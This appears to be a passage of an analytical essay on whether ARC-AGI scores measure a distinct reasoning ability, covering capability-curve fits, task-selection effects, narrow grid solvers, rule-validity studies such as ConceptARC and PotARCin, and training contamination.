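Four of the five predictions are within about two points of the actual score. This is weaker evidence for the curve than it seems, because any curve that flattens out near 0% and 100% will be close for very weak or very strong models, and Epoch may have used some of these scores to fit it. Models with an ECI near 145 would test the curve better, because scores change fastest there. The o3 preview can't be used for this test, because Epoch's ECI for o3 describes the version released four months later.

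GPT-4o scored near zero on ARC-AGI-1, but its ECI was almost 17 points below the benchmark's difficulty, so a low score is what we would expect if a single general capability determined the results. The plateau from 2020 to 2024 could therefore mean that ARC was a very hard test of an ordinary ability. However, Epoch estimated the difficulty from later results, and nobody could have known in 2021 that models would start to do well at an ECI of about 145. A benchmark that measured something language models completely lacked would have produced the same low scores at the time.

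Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception, because it does better on ARC than its ECI predicts. Its score of 98% would be expected from a model with an ECI of about 164, but the upper end of Epoch's interval for it is 157. It also has the highest ARC-AGI-2 score of the nine models, with only the fifth-highest ECI. A separate ability would produce this pattern, but so would practice with coloured grids or general skill at handling images and layouts. One model's results on two tests in the same format are at most a hint of a separate ability to find rules. It would be good evidence if several models beat their predictions on both ARC and letter-string puzzles.

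### Does a sudden jump need a separate ability?

ARC-AGI-3 scores went from 0.5% to 62.7% in just over five months. A steady rise in general capability can produce a sudden jump if scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability increases, so the jump alone doesn't show that AI gained a new ability.

To see how, take the ECI equation and choose the curve that passes exactly through two models from OpenAI. One is GPT-5.5, with an ECI of 158.67 and a reported ARC-AGI-3 score of 0.43%. The other is GPT-6 Astra, with an ECI of 167 and a score of 62.7%. Solving the equation backwards turns the two scores into −5.44 and +0.52, so

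slope = (0.52 + 5.44) ÷ (167 − 158.67) = 0.72

difficulty = 167 − 0.52 ÷ 0.72 = 166.3

On this curve, models with ECIs of 160, 162, 164, 166 and 168 would score 1%, 4%, 16%, 45% and 77%. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, each step takes about seven weeks. A constant rise in capability would therefore appear on the leaderboard as months of little progress followed by a rapid rise.

So the jump itself doesn't require a separate ability. A stricter test is whether the curve can predict models that were not used to draw it:

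| Model | ECI | Predicted ARC-AGI-3 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.06 | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.59 | 3.4% | 30.2% |

The curve's prediction for Sol is too low, but the error is within the uncertainty in Sol's ECI. Sol's score of 7.8% corresponds to an ECI of 162.8 on the curve, well inside Epoch's interval of 158.7 to 164.4. The curve underpredicts Opus 5 by more. Opus 5's score corresponds to an ECI of 165.1, slightly above the top of its interval, 164.7. Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as Sol even though the two models have almost the same ECI, so general capability can't account for the difference by itself.

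A curve through two points fits both perfectly even if both scores are unusual, and each point here has a problem. Astra's ECI comes from a different edition. Replacing it with 165.3, the value on Epoch's trend line for the best model on Astra's release date, raises the predictions only to 3.6% for Sol and 5.7% for Opus 5. GPT-5.5's score is so close to zero that luck on a few levels could have changed it by a factor of several. But it can't have been above 1.5%, or Opus 4.8 wouldn't have set a record a month later. If we use 1.5% instead of 0.43%, the prediction for Opus 5 is still only 7%.

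ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency rather than the share of right answers, and its formula squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, which makes the curve steeper. A model that cut its actions from ten times the human baseline to 1.25 times would raise its score from 1% to 64% without solving any more levels. The scoring formula probably explains part of why ARC-AGI-3's slope of 0.72 is more than three times that of ARC-AGI-1.

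The miss on Opus 5 may have more to do with the harness than with ability. Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved an old open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the low score to two settings. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other let the model compress a long history instead of losing it. In one public game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

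Drawing the curve through two Claude models instead gives a rough check of this explanation. Using Opus 4.8 (157.73, 1.5%) and Opus 5 (161.59, 30.2%), both from the September edition, gives a slope of 0.87 and a difficulty of 162.6. This curve predicts 21% for Sol, which is well above its official score of 7.8% but close to three times that score, 23%. It also predicts 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which is far above its 62.7% but close to the 99.9% it got with OpenAI's memory features.

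The match is close, but such matches are easy to find after seeing the scores. The same curve predicts 3% for GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and tripling that gives only about 1.3%. OpenAI's threefold gain also may not apply exactly to the secret games. In addition, ARC Prize changed its prompt for the games when it tested Opus 4.8, because GPT and Gemini models had responded to the old one differently from other models, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. Still, the harness could plausibly explain most of the gap between Sol and Opus 5, and anyone crediting Opus 5 with a special talent for unfamiliar games would first have to rule that out.

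### When rankings disagree

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol briefly held the record on ARC-AGI-3 while Claude Fable 5 had a higher ECI, 162.5 to Sol's 161.1. These results don't establish that the more generally capable model did worse on ARC. A leaderboard ranks only the models on it, so Sol's record doesn't show that it beat Fable 5 unless Fable 5 has a score on the same games. Epoch's intervals for the two models also overlap almost completely, so it isn't clear which had the greater general capability.

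Comparisons between models that have both ECI and ARC scores are more useful. Opus 4.8's ECI is 1.8 points higher than Opus 4.7's, but its ARC-AGI-2 score is lower, at 72.1% versus 75.8%. Part of the reason may be that ARC Prize left out Opus 4.8's result at maximum effort because technical errors kept the model from finishing the test. GPT-5.5 has a higher ECI than Opus 4.8 but did worse on ARC-AGI-3, where both scored close to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is the hardest of these to dismiss, because it scored five points higher than Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-2 despite having an ECI three points lower.

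A more recent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score from many tests. Claude Fable 5.2 leads that index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. TecStudio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 53 on a coding index, the same as GPT-6 Astra, and came seventh on an index from the evaluation company Vals AI. Some users complained that it repeated steps in a loop and stopped during long tasks to ask strange questions.

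ARC is not the only test on which GPT-6.2 Astra does at least as well as Fable 5.2. OpenAI reports that its model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The companies' best models are now so close that their order changes from one test to the next, even when ARC is left out. A perfect score is also a poor basis for comparison, because a model gets 100% whether it is slightly better than needed or far better.

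### How the choice of tasks makes ARC look separate

ARC Prize wants tasks that "remain hard for AI systems, yet easy for humans" (*ARC Prize 2025*, its 2026 technical report on the 2025 competition). This is partly why new versions of ARC look unrelated to other benchmarks when they come out.

Choosing tasks this way can make a test of an ordinary ability look like a test of something special. Suppose designers have a pool of 100 puzzles. People solve 80 of them, a strong model solves 60 of those 80, and a weak model solves 30 of those 60. The designers keep only the 20 puzzles that people can solve and neither model can. On this final test, people score 100% and both models score zero. People's lead over the strong model has grown from 20 points to 100, and the strong model's 30-point lead over the weak one has disappeared. The scores no longer correlate with general capability, even though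 the puzzles and the models are the same as before.

The choice of tasks also exaggerates later progress. Suppose the next model solves 75 of the original 100 puzzles, including 8 of the 20 that made it into the test. It scores 15 points higher than the strong model on the full pool, but on the test, AI's score rises from 0% to 40%. So neither the low scores at launch nor the rapid rise afterwards is good evidence of a separate ability. Real selection is less extreme, since ARC Prize designs the tasks to be hard for AI and doesn't simply filter a pool, but the effect is in the same direction.

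The selection effect can't fully explain the low scores on ARC. Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so he couldn't have chosen its puzzles based on which ones the language models of the next few years failed. Those models still did badly on it, while reaching high scores on one benchmark after another. This is probably the best evidence in the score history that ARC tested something other benchmarks missed, at least at the time. But on Epoch's curve, the same failures indicate only that the puzzles were very hard for the models of the time.

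Models released after a version of ARC avoid the problem, because the designers couldn't have tested tasks on them. Almost all the models in the rank correlation came out after ARC-AGI-2, which was released in March 2025. Only o3 existed in any form before then. The correlation between the models' ranks on ARC-AGI-2 and on the ECI was 0.77, but it should have been weak if the puzzles measured an ability unrelated to general capability. The models whose two ranks differed most were all strong ones with similar ECIs.

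## Can a system solve ARC and do nothing else?

The models in those comparisons can all do many things besides ARC. But engineers have built programs that only solve ARC puzzles, and some score well, so a high score doesn't by itself show general intelligence, however well ARC scores track other scores among general-purpose models. Chollet had this worry in 2019, when he warned that ARC might contain shortcuts.

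### From hand-written searches to small networks

The oldest method is brute-force search. A programmer writes a set of grid operations, such as "mirror the grid" or "keep the largest object", and the computer tries combinations until one turns every demonstration input into its output. Such a program won the first public ARC competition in 2020. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) reports that it solved 21% of the private test set and that the record had reached only 30% by 2023. The number of combinations grows too fast for the method to go much further. With 100 operations, there are a million sequences of three and a trillion of six.

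A cleverer search can avoid most of those combinations. AlexNot, a system by Case and Danger that has no neural network, looks for the program that describes a puzzle most compactly, and hand-made detectors for core knowledge guide its search. It uses about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle and scores 13.3% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, even though the benchmark's designers had removed the puzzles that brute force could solve.

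Test-time training means a system keeps learning after it receives the test puzzles. The ARChitects and NVARC used it to win the 2024 and 2025 competitions. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how the ARChitects' system then chose an answer. It generated several candidates and ranked them by the probability the model gave them when the puzzle was rotated or flipped. Both winners started from ordinary language models, which aren't narrow, but the finished systems only produce grids.

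Other entrants didn't use a language model. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers), thousands of times fewer than a large language model. ARC Prize reports that it scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It starts with a draft answer and some working memory. In each round it updates the memory several times and then revises the answer, for up to 16 rounds.

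*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined what produced a released Tiny Recursive Model's score on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. The model scored 40% when it answered 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and took a majority vote, but 29.25% with one copy and no vote. Recursion at test time contributed much less. With voting, the score rose from 38.25% after the first step to 40.5% after the fourth.

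The audit also found that the score fell to zero when the researchers replaced each puzzle's ID number with a blank or a wrong one. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that researchers normally turn the demonstrations into training examples for these networks and show none of them at answer time. The ID is then the only clue to which rule applies. A person who saw a test grid without its demonstrations would fail too, so the zero score doesn't imply cheating. It does show that the trained network can't take on a new puzzle until somebody trains it on that puzzle.

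Recursion may not be necessary. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, the blogger mvakde describes training a small transformer, the standard design for language models, from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The model scored 44% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. mvakde also objects to calling the Tiny Recursive Model a 7-million-parameter model, because it trains at least 100 million more parameters to store the puzzle IDs.

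The technology company Cognizant scored much higher with a 75-million-parameter transformer. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports about 76% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 and 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Eight such models working together scored 80% and 22%. These are the company's own figures, and the 76% would probably be lower on an official test because the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are harder than the public ones.

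CompressARC is the most extreme case. It has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. For each puzzle, it starts again from random parameter values, trains for about 20 minutes and gives one answer. ARC Prize reports that it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

### How Cognizant's model chooses two answers

The falling-cells puzzle can show how Cognizant's method works. The candidate answers and probabilities below are made up.

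1. **Alter the demonstrations.** The system recolours, rotates, reflects and enlarges the grids, and changes each input and output in the same way. Here is the first demonstration after a quarter-turn clockwise, with colour 3 changed to 7. The cells now slide left.

```
Original                Turned and recoloured
0 3 0     0 0 0         0 0 0     0 0 0
0 0 0  →  0 0 0         0 0 7  →  7 0 0
0 0 0     0 3 0         0 0 0     0 0 0
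```

2. **Train the model.** It learns from altered demonstrations of many puzzles, including the ones it will have to solve, but never sees their test answers. Each cell comes with its row, its column and a number for the grid it belongs to.
3. **Generate candidates.** The model gets one demonstration and the test input and writes the output cell by cell. The system repeats this with altered versions of the puzzle. Say it produces the right answer (A), an answer without the 4 (B) and an answer with only two rows (C).
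4. **Undo the alterations.** The system turns each answer back and restores its colours, so that it can compare them.
5. **Discard impossible answers.** In every demonstration the output is the same size as the input, so C goes.
6. **Rank the rest.** The system calculates how probable the model finds each answer in several altered views. If A gets 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 and B gets 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, B leads in the first view but A has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.33.
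7. **Submit the top two.** A is right, so the system earns the point. It would have earned it even with B ranked first.

The Tiny Recursive Model replaces step 6 with a vote. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), the usual procedure makes about 880 altered copies of each test input and ranks the answers by number of votes and average confidence.

People who had studied ARC supplied a lot of this. Several teams removed one ingredient at a time and measured the effect on ARC-AGI-1:

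| What the designers supplied | Source | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column positions | mvakde | 44% | 24% |
| A learned label for each puzzle | mvakde | 44% | 24% |
| Training on other puzzles | mvakde | 44% | 20% |
| Altered copies and a vote | Roye-Azar and colleagues | 40% | 29% |
| Training to predict four cells ahead | Cognizant | 76% | 70% |

The training puzzles are also very similar to the test puzzles. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) lists a typical training mixture: the official training puzzles, the demonstrations from the public evaluation puzzles, a similar collection called ConceptARC, and artificial variants of the official puzzles. According to mvakde, the ARC-AGI-1 training set contains every concept needed to solve the evaluation puzzles.

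### The 2026 competitions

Entries for the 2026 ARC Prize closed on 2 November, and the results are due on 4 December. Some entrants have already published their scores on the semi-private evaluation set. Nguyen and Trinh's comparison is especially informative because they ran a specialised model and two general ones on ARC-AGI-2 with the same limit of twelve hours on four modest graphics cards.

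The specialised model, NVARC's grid model, averaged 29.0% as released and 33.1% after further training on 1,920 real puzzles and better use of the hardware. The general models were two versions of Qwen3.8, an open language model that reasons at length before it answers. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 44.0% and the larger one 56.7%, though the researchers had too few runs to estimate how much those two scores vary.

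They also tried to improve the grid model with 95,993 artificial puzzles built from 12,000 different rules. None of the versions trained on these puzzles beat the one trained on real puzzles. Either more training had stopped helping or the artificial puzzles were the wrong kind. The typical artificial grid had about twice as many cells as a real one, and the output seldom had the same shape as the input, whereas in real puzzles the shapes usually match.

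Narrow systems have done far worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) reports an entry that learned from all 25 public games and then scored 0.20 out of 100 on hidden ones. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53, 13.7 times that of the June milestone prize winner, but its system combines a general language model with hand-built software that picks out objects on the screen. Hand-built tools can also be useless outside the game they were made for. In a test that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a custom harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

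### Did o3 succeed by massive trialling?

Pfister and Jud argue that the big general models also solve ARC in a narrow way. They point out that every grid puzzle has the same structure. The solver has to combine operations from a small, known set, and it can check any guess against the demonstrations before answering.

Most problems outside ARC don't come already framed, and people usually can't test solutions to them freely. Someone planning a journey first has to decide whether to compare routes by price, time or something else, and Pfister and Jud think framing a problem is much harder than searching for the best option afterwards. A surgeon can't try a thousand procedures on a patient to find one that works. A system could solve ARC by "massive trialling" of combinations of known operations, which they say o3 did, but in their view such a method can't lead to AGI.

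They are largely right about the puzzles. The 2020 winner worked this way, and Nguyen and Trinh found that a program that reproduced all the demonstrations usually gave the right answer. But a wrong rule can also fit the demonstrations, so a solver also needs a way to choose between rules that fit.

The claim about o3 is weaker. Chollet's similar account of o3 was only a guess, but the costs allow a rough check. Pfister and Jud cite an estimate of $346,000 for the run that scored 87.5%. The run that scored 75.7% used about 1/172 of the computing, which would be roughly $2,000, or $20 for each of the 100 puzzles. So using about 172 times as much computing added less than 12 points. But even $20 pays for a lot of reasoning, so o3 may have tried many ideas in the cheaper run too.

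Later models cost far less per puzzle. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, give a cost of $4,500 for o3, which is higher than Pfister and Jud's estimate, and $1.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 93% on ARC-AGI-1. They attribute most of the fall in cost over the first year to models making fewer attempts in parallel. That is a problem for the trialling explanation, but cost is a poor measure of the number of trials, because computing also gets cheaper and a single long chain of reasoning can contain many guesses.

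Counting tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes, gives a better idea of how many rules it can try. In the competition, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model could write about 62,000 tokens per test input. If describing and checking a rule takes 200 tokens (an invented but not extreme figure), the model can try about 300 rules. A blind search through sequences of just three operations, from a stock of 100, would have to cover a million. The model must therefore be starting with fairly good guesses. People also solve puzzles by guessing and checking, so some trial and error hardly counts against a model.

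Pfister and Jud could reply that good guesses come from skills the model picked up in training. That may well be true, but it is a different objection, about what the model had practised rather than how many combinations it tried.

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case for them, because its unstated goals and its penalty for wasted moves remove both advantages they describe. General models have still made large gains on it. A model can try out ideas in its reasoning without lowering its score, but first it has to learn enough about the game to know what to try.

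### Practice, priors and efficient learning

Chollet can attribute most narrow solvers' scores to practice. NVARC's model, for example, was trained on 3.26 million samples. That explanation doesn't work for CompressARC, which has no training before it attempts a puzzle. Its 20% score must come from the puzzle itself and whatever its designers built into the network, and Chollet's formula counts that design as a prior.

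Narrow solvers also do much worse on ARC-AGI-2:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% | 5.0 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% | 5.6 |
| mvakde's transformer | 44% | 7% | 6.3 |
| Cognizant's transformer | 76% | 17% | 4.5 |
| Eight Cognizant transformers | 80% | 22% | 3.6 |

How far a system's score drops seems to depend mostly on how strong the system is, because a harder test hurts a middling system more than an excellent one. The small systems' scores in the table fell by more than a factor of three, while Claude Opus 4.6 only went from 93% to 69%. A big drop doesn't necessarily mean a system is narrow, since o3, a general model, scored just 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues report drops by a factor of two to three for every type of system and conclude that all of them are bad at combining rules, but Opus's much smaller drop doesn't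 fit that conclusion very well.

Another defence is that the small networks deserve their scores because they learn well. mvakde values ARC mainly as a test of how much a system can learn from little data, and a network that scores 44% after training from scratch on about a thousand puzzles does seem to learn efficiently. Cognizant makes a similar point about cost. Its figure of four hours on one graphics card includes all the training, whereas the published costs of commercial models don't.

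By Chollet's definition, then, a small network could count as more intelligent than a large language model with the same score, at least if the scope is coloured-grid puzzles. But the designers' contributions count as priors, which lower a system's intelligence under this definition, and nobody has measured them. Efficiency on grids is also not evidence of efficiency on other tasks, so this argument supports calling the network intelligent but not generally intelligent.

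Some of the methods apply more widely than the systems they produce. The Tiny Recursive Model's design also does well on hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes when researchers train it on them, and Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to recover differential equations from noisy data. In each case, though, people had to refit the method to the new problem, whereas a general model can go from a grid puzzle to a tax question without refitting.

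### What a narrow solver implies about a general model

A narrow ARC solver doesn't show that a general model gets its score in the same way. But an AI company can train a large model on the same kind of artificial puzzles that NVARC used, which could give the model a narrow puzzle skill alongside its other abilities. Anyone who suspects such training has reason to trust the model's ARC score less, because its good essays and code would then be no evidence that the score came from general ability.

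Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say you think it's an even bet whether a model has a general ability to find rules. Of models that have it, 80% would pass some ARC threshold, and of those that don't, only 5% would. A pass then raises the probability that the model has the ability to

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.05) = 94%

If puzzle training lets 40% of the models without the ability pass, the same result gives only

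0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.40) = 67%

Because narrow solvers exist, a high ARC score is weaker evidence of general intelligence, but it is still evidence. How much weaker depends on what the developer did, which is why *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) recommends that comparisons state how new the puzzles were and how much the solver was adapted to ARC.

The answer also depends on the version and the score. A score of 75% on ARC-AGI-1 is weak evidence of general ability, because a 75-million-parameter network can match it on the public puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, NVARC's grid model scored 34.9% in its best run in Nguyen and Trinh's tests, and no known narrow system comes near the leading general models, which score 70% or more. The gap might be smaller if a narrow system had a big company's budget, since nearly all of them run on cheap hardware.

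The comparison on equal hardware suggests that general ability helps. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the grid model by 11 points. Nguyen and Trinh's extra ARC training doesn't explain this lead, because the original model had scored 42.4% when ARC Prize tested it without a time limit. But Qwen is nearly seven times the size of the grid model, and its developer may have trained it on similar puzzles.

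Cutting a general model down would be a more direct test. To fit the larger Qwen model into memory, Nguyen and Trinh removed about 42% of its "experts", the sub-networks that share the model's work. They chose which to keep partly by which ones the model used on ARC puzzles, and this version got their best score, 56.7%. When they chose only by how often the model used each expert on ARC, accuracy fell. Solving the puzzles may therefore draw on parts of the model that also do other work, although the selection method could also explain the drop. Researchers could now test the cut-down model on tasks that don't involve grids. If it had lost most of its other abilities but kept its ARC score, that would be good evidence of a narrow solver inside a general model.

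## Does a high ARC score show the ability it is said to measure?

An ARC score counts correct grids but doesn't show how a model produced them. Even a general model could be using rules that happen to work on one test grid but would fail on the next. To check for this, researchers have asked models to state their rules and given them other tasks that anyone who understood the rule could do. These experiments test ARC's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim.

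### Correct grids from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied the rules behind models' answers to ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in ARC's format. ConceptARC has 480 test grids, 30 for each of 16 ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 one attempt per test grid to provide both the output grid and the rule in plain English.

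The researchers gave the model the grids as rows of digits in some runs and as images in others. They also varied whether it could write and run Python code. They compared its answers with those of people who had solved the same puzzles as images in an earlier study. The table gives the share of correct grids, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

| Solver | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
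|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 76% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 60% | 4% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 55% | 5% | 7% |
| People | – | – | 73% | – |

The model o3 did slightly better than people when given ARC tasks as digits, but far worse when given the same images people saw.

The team then sorted the rules by hand into three groups. An intended rule uses the idea that the puzzle's designer had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on some other pattern, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them. One person classified each rule and a second reviewed it. Four people also classified a sample of 192 rules separately, and any two of them agreed 85% of the time on average.

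In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Colours are labelled with digits, whose numerical order should not matter. But Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often, sort them by digit and pick the second smallest. On an invented row such as 2 5 8, both rules give 5. On 5 2 8, the right answer is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. In another puzzle, with overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. That rule worked on the demonstrations, but it has nothing to do with which shape is underneath.

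Here are the results for text with Python. The last column is arithmetic from the study's percentages.

| Solver | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Wrong grids with an intended rule | All answers with an intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 27% | 9% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 6% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 30% | 57% |
| People | 7% | unknown | at least 54% |

The figures for people are rough because the earlier study collected rules only for correct grids, and 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding these raises the figure for people from 7% to 9%, still much lower than o3's 27%.

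o3's grid accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher than Claude's, but the two models stated the intended rule equally often (last column). Claude more often found the rule but failed to apply it. Some of its errors were only in formatting, and it would have scored 59% instead of 55% if correct grids in the wrong format had counted.

With images, accuracy understates how well the models found the rules. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the grids but got only 29% of the grids right, while Gemini stated it for 24% and got 6% right. The models often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. They also seem to have trouble copying in text. On puzzles about cleaning up a noisy picture, where the solver has to reproduce most of the grid, o3 scored 47% and people 89%. On counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single row, o3 scored 80% and people 61%.

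There are reasons not to read too much into the 27%. People saw colours, so they couldn't have used the order of the digits even if they had wanted to. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take the same shortcuts if they had to work from digits, which nobody has tested. The format probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because 30% of o3's correct grids came without an intended rule when it worked from images. (It could use Python in those runs, so it may have turned the pictures back into numbers.)

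A stated rule also may not be the one that produced the grid. The rule matched the grid in over 90% of cases, but a model could work out the grid another way and describe it afterwards. When the researchers gave each model the same 48 grids three times, the model's rule fell in the same class all three times for only about 55% of the grids. The models don't seem to have one settled way to solve a given puzzle.

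A deeper problem is that the "intended" rules are the humanlike ones. Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't require a system to think in human concepts, so an unusual rule that always worked would be just as good. The unintended rules count against the models only if those rules fail on new examples of the same puzzle, and ConceptARC has too few examples per rule to check this properly.

### Five uses of one rule

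Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, provide that check with programs that generate fresh examples of a puzzle and verify answers to them. PotARCin shows a model the usual demonstrations and then tests its grasp of the rule in five ways. For the falling-cells puzzle, the tests would be:

- **Definition:** write a program that makes the cells fall. It has to work on the original puzzle and on about 300 other examples.
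- **Classification:** decide which of five input–output pairs follow the rule. The model passes only if it gets all five right.
- **Constrained generation:** invent a new grid and show how it looks after the cells have fallen.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule, for example one where a cell has stopped in mid-air.
- **Inversion:** look at a grid of settled cells and give a starting grid that would lead to it.

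The researchers used the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new puzzles of their own. They ran everything twice. In the table, "plain" is the share of ordinary test grids that a model got right, and "all five" is the share of puzzles on which it passed every test. "If unrelated" is the score we would expect if passing one test were independent of passing another.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1, plain | ARC-AGI-1, all five | ARC-AGI-1, if unrelated | New puzzles, plain | New puzzles, all five |
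|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 40% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 30% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 34% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 8% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 20% | 17% | 2% |

For the three proprietary models (the first three rows), scores on the public puzzles fell from 84–89% to 38–58%. Part of this drop is expected, because requiring five passes at once lowers any score. A solver that passed each test 90% of the time would pass all five only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time if its mistakes were unrelated. The same requirement lowers classification scores. GPT-5.4 judged about 96% of the individual pairs correctly but got all five right on only 84% of the puzzles.

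Beger and colleagues examined how much of the failure came from the variety of the tests. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. One round of five different tests exposed at least one failure 25.5% of the time, while giving the same test five times did so 20.2% of the time. Repetition alone would therefore have exposed most of these failures, which suggests unreliability more than a shallow grasp of the rule. The difference also nearly disappears, at 15.0% against 14.4%, when the test of inventing a new example is left out.

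Each test also began a new conversation, so the model had to find the rule again, whereas a person would normally remember it for the next question. Nobody has given the five tests to a group of people. For the new puzzles, the researchers only checked that at least one colleague besides the puzzle's author could produce the right grid. People make slips too, so their score on all five tests would also fall below their plain score, by an unknown amount.

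Judging each test separately is fairer. On the public puzzles, the three proprietary models did about as well at editing and inversion as at the ordinary task. They did worse at writing a program, scoring 67% to 79%. The program-writing test checks the rule on hundreds of examples, so it comes closest to answering the question ConceptARC left open.

On the public puzzles, Claude wrote at least 591 programs in 800 attempts that got the demonstrations and the test grid right, and about 90% of those also worked on all the fresh examples. On the new puzzles, it wrote at least 60 such programs in 100 attempts, and 25 of them worked on the fresh examples. All 60 would have earned the point under ARC's scoring. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each wrote about 20 such programs on the new puzzles, and about four in ten of those failed on the fresh examples.

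This is the best evidence in either study that a correct grid can come from a rule that doesn't generalise. It isn't conclusive, because a few demonstrations seldom settle every detail of a rule, and a program can fail on a case they left open. A team member checked that at least 50 generated examples per new puzzle followed the intended rule, which makes such failures less likely but doesn't exclude them. When the researchers used a broader generator that stretched the public puzzles' rules, only about 3% of the programs passed, so the result depends heavily on the choice of examples.

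The models were also bad at spotting plausible mistakes. On the new puzzles, Claude accepted 65% of the wrong answers that people had made or designed, and GPT-5.4 accepted 47%. All these figures come from runs at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning would probably improve them. On the public puzzles, Claude's score on all five tests rose from 22% with no reasoning budget to 38% with one.

### How much ARC the models had already seen

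On the ordinary task, the same three models scored 84–89% on the public puzzles and 31–64% on the new ones. The new puzzles may be harder. Their designers informally estimate that their difficulty falls between that of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The other explanation is that the models had been trained on the public puzzles.

Beger and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation that Claude Opus 4.6, like o3, was trained on ARC-AGI-1 data. That training alone doesn't let a model memorise the secret answers, because each puzzle "follows a different underlying logic", according to *ARC Prize 2025*.

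But the ARC Prize Foundation now thinks that practice can get around this defence, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes how. A developer asks a model to make up similar puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. If they cover the space of possible ARC rules densely enough, a secret puzzle will always be close to one the model has practised, and the model will have little left to work out on the spot. The foundation believes this has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

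The published evidence that Gemini 3 Deep Think trained on millions of ARC-like puzzles is one line of its reasoning. While solving a puzzle, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, so the model recognised the format. This is far from enough to show that it trained on millions of similar puzzles, because the colour code also appears in public software and discussions of ARC.

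In an experiment in the appendix of the ConceptARC paper, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC's puzzles with symbols such as ! and ?, and gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation puzzles in both forms. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles were otherwise the same, so a solver that had only learned to find rules should have done equally well. The researchers conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits, meaning it had learned habits specific to them. However, language models are trained on far more tables of numbers than tables of punctuation, so they might process the symbols less accurately even if they had never been trained on ARC. Giving the model another reasoning test in both forms would help separate these explanations.

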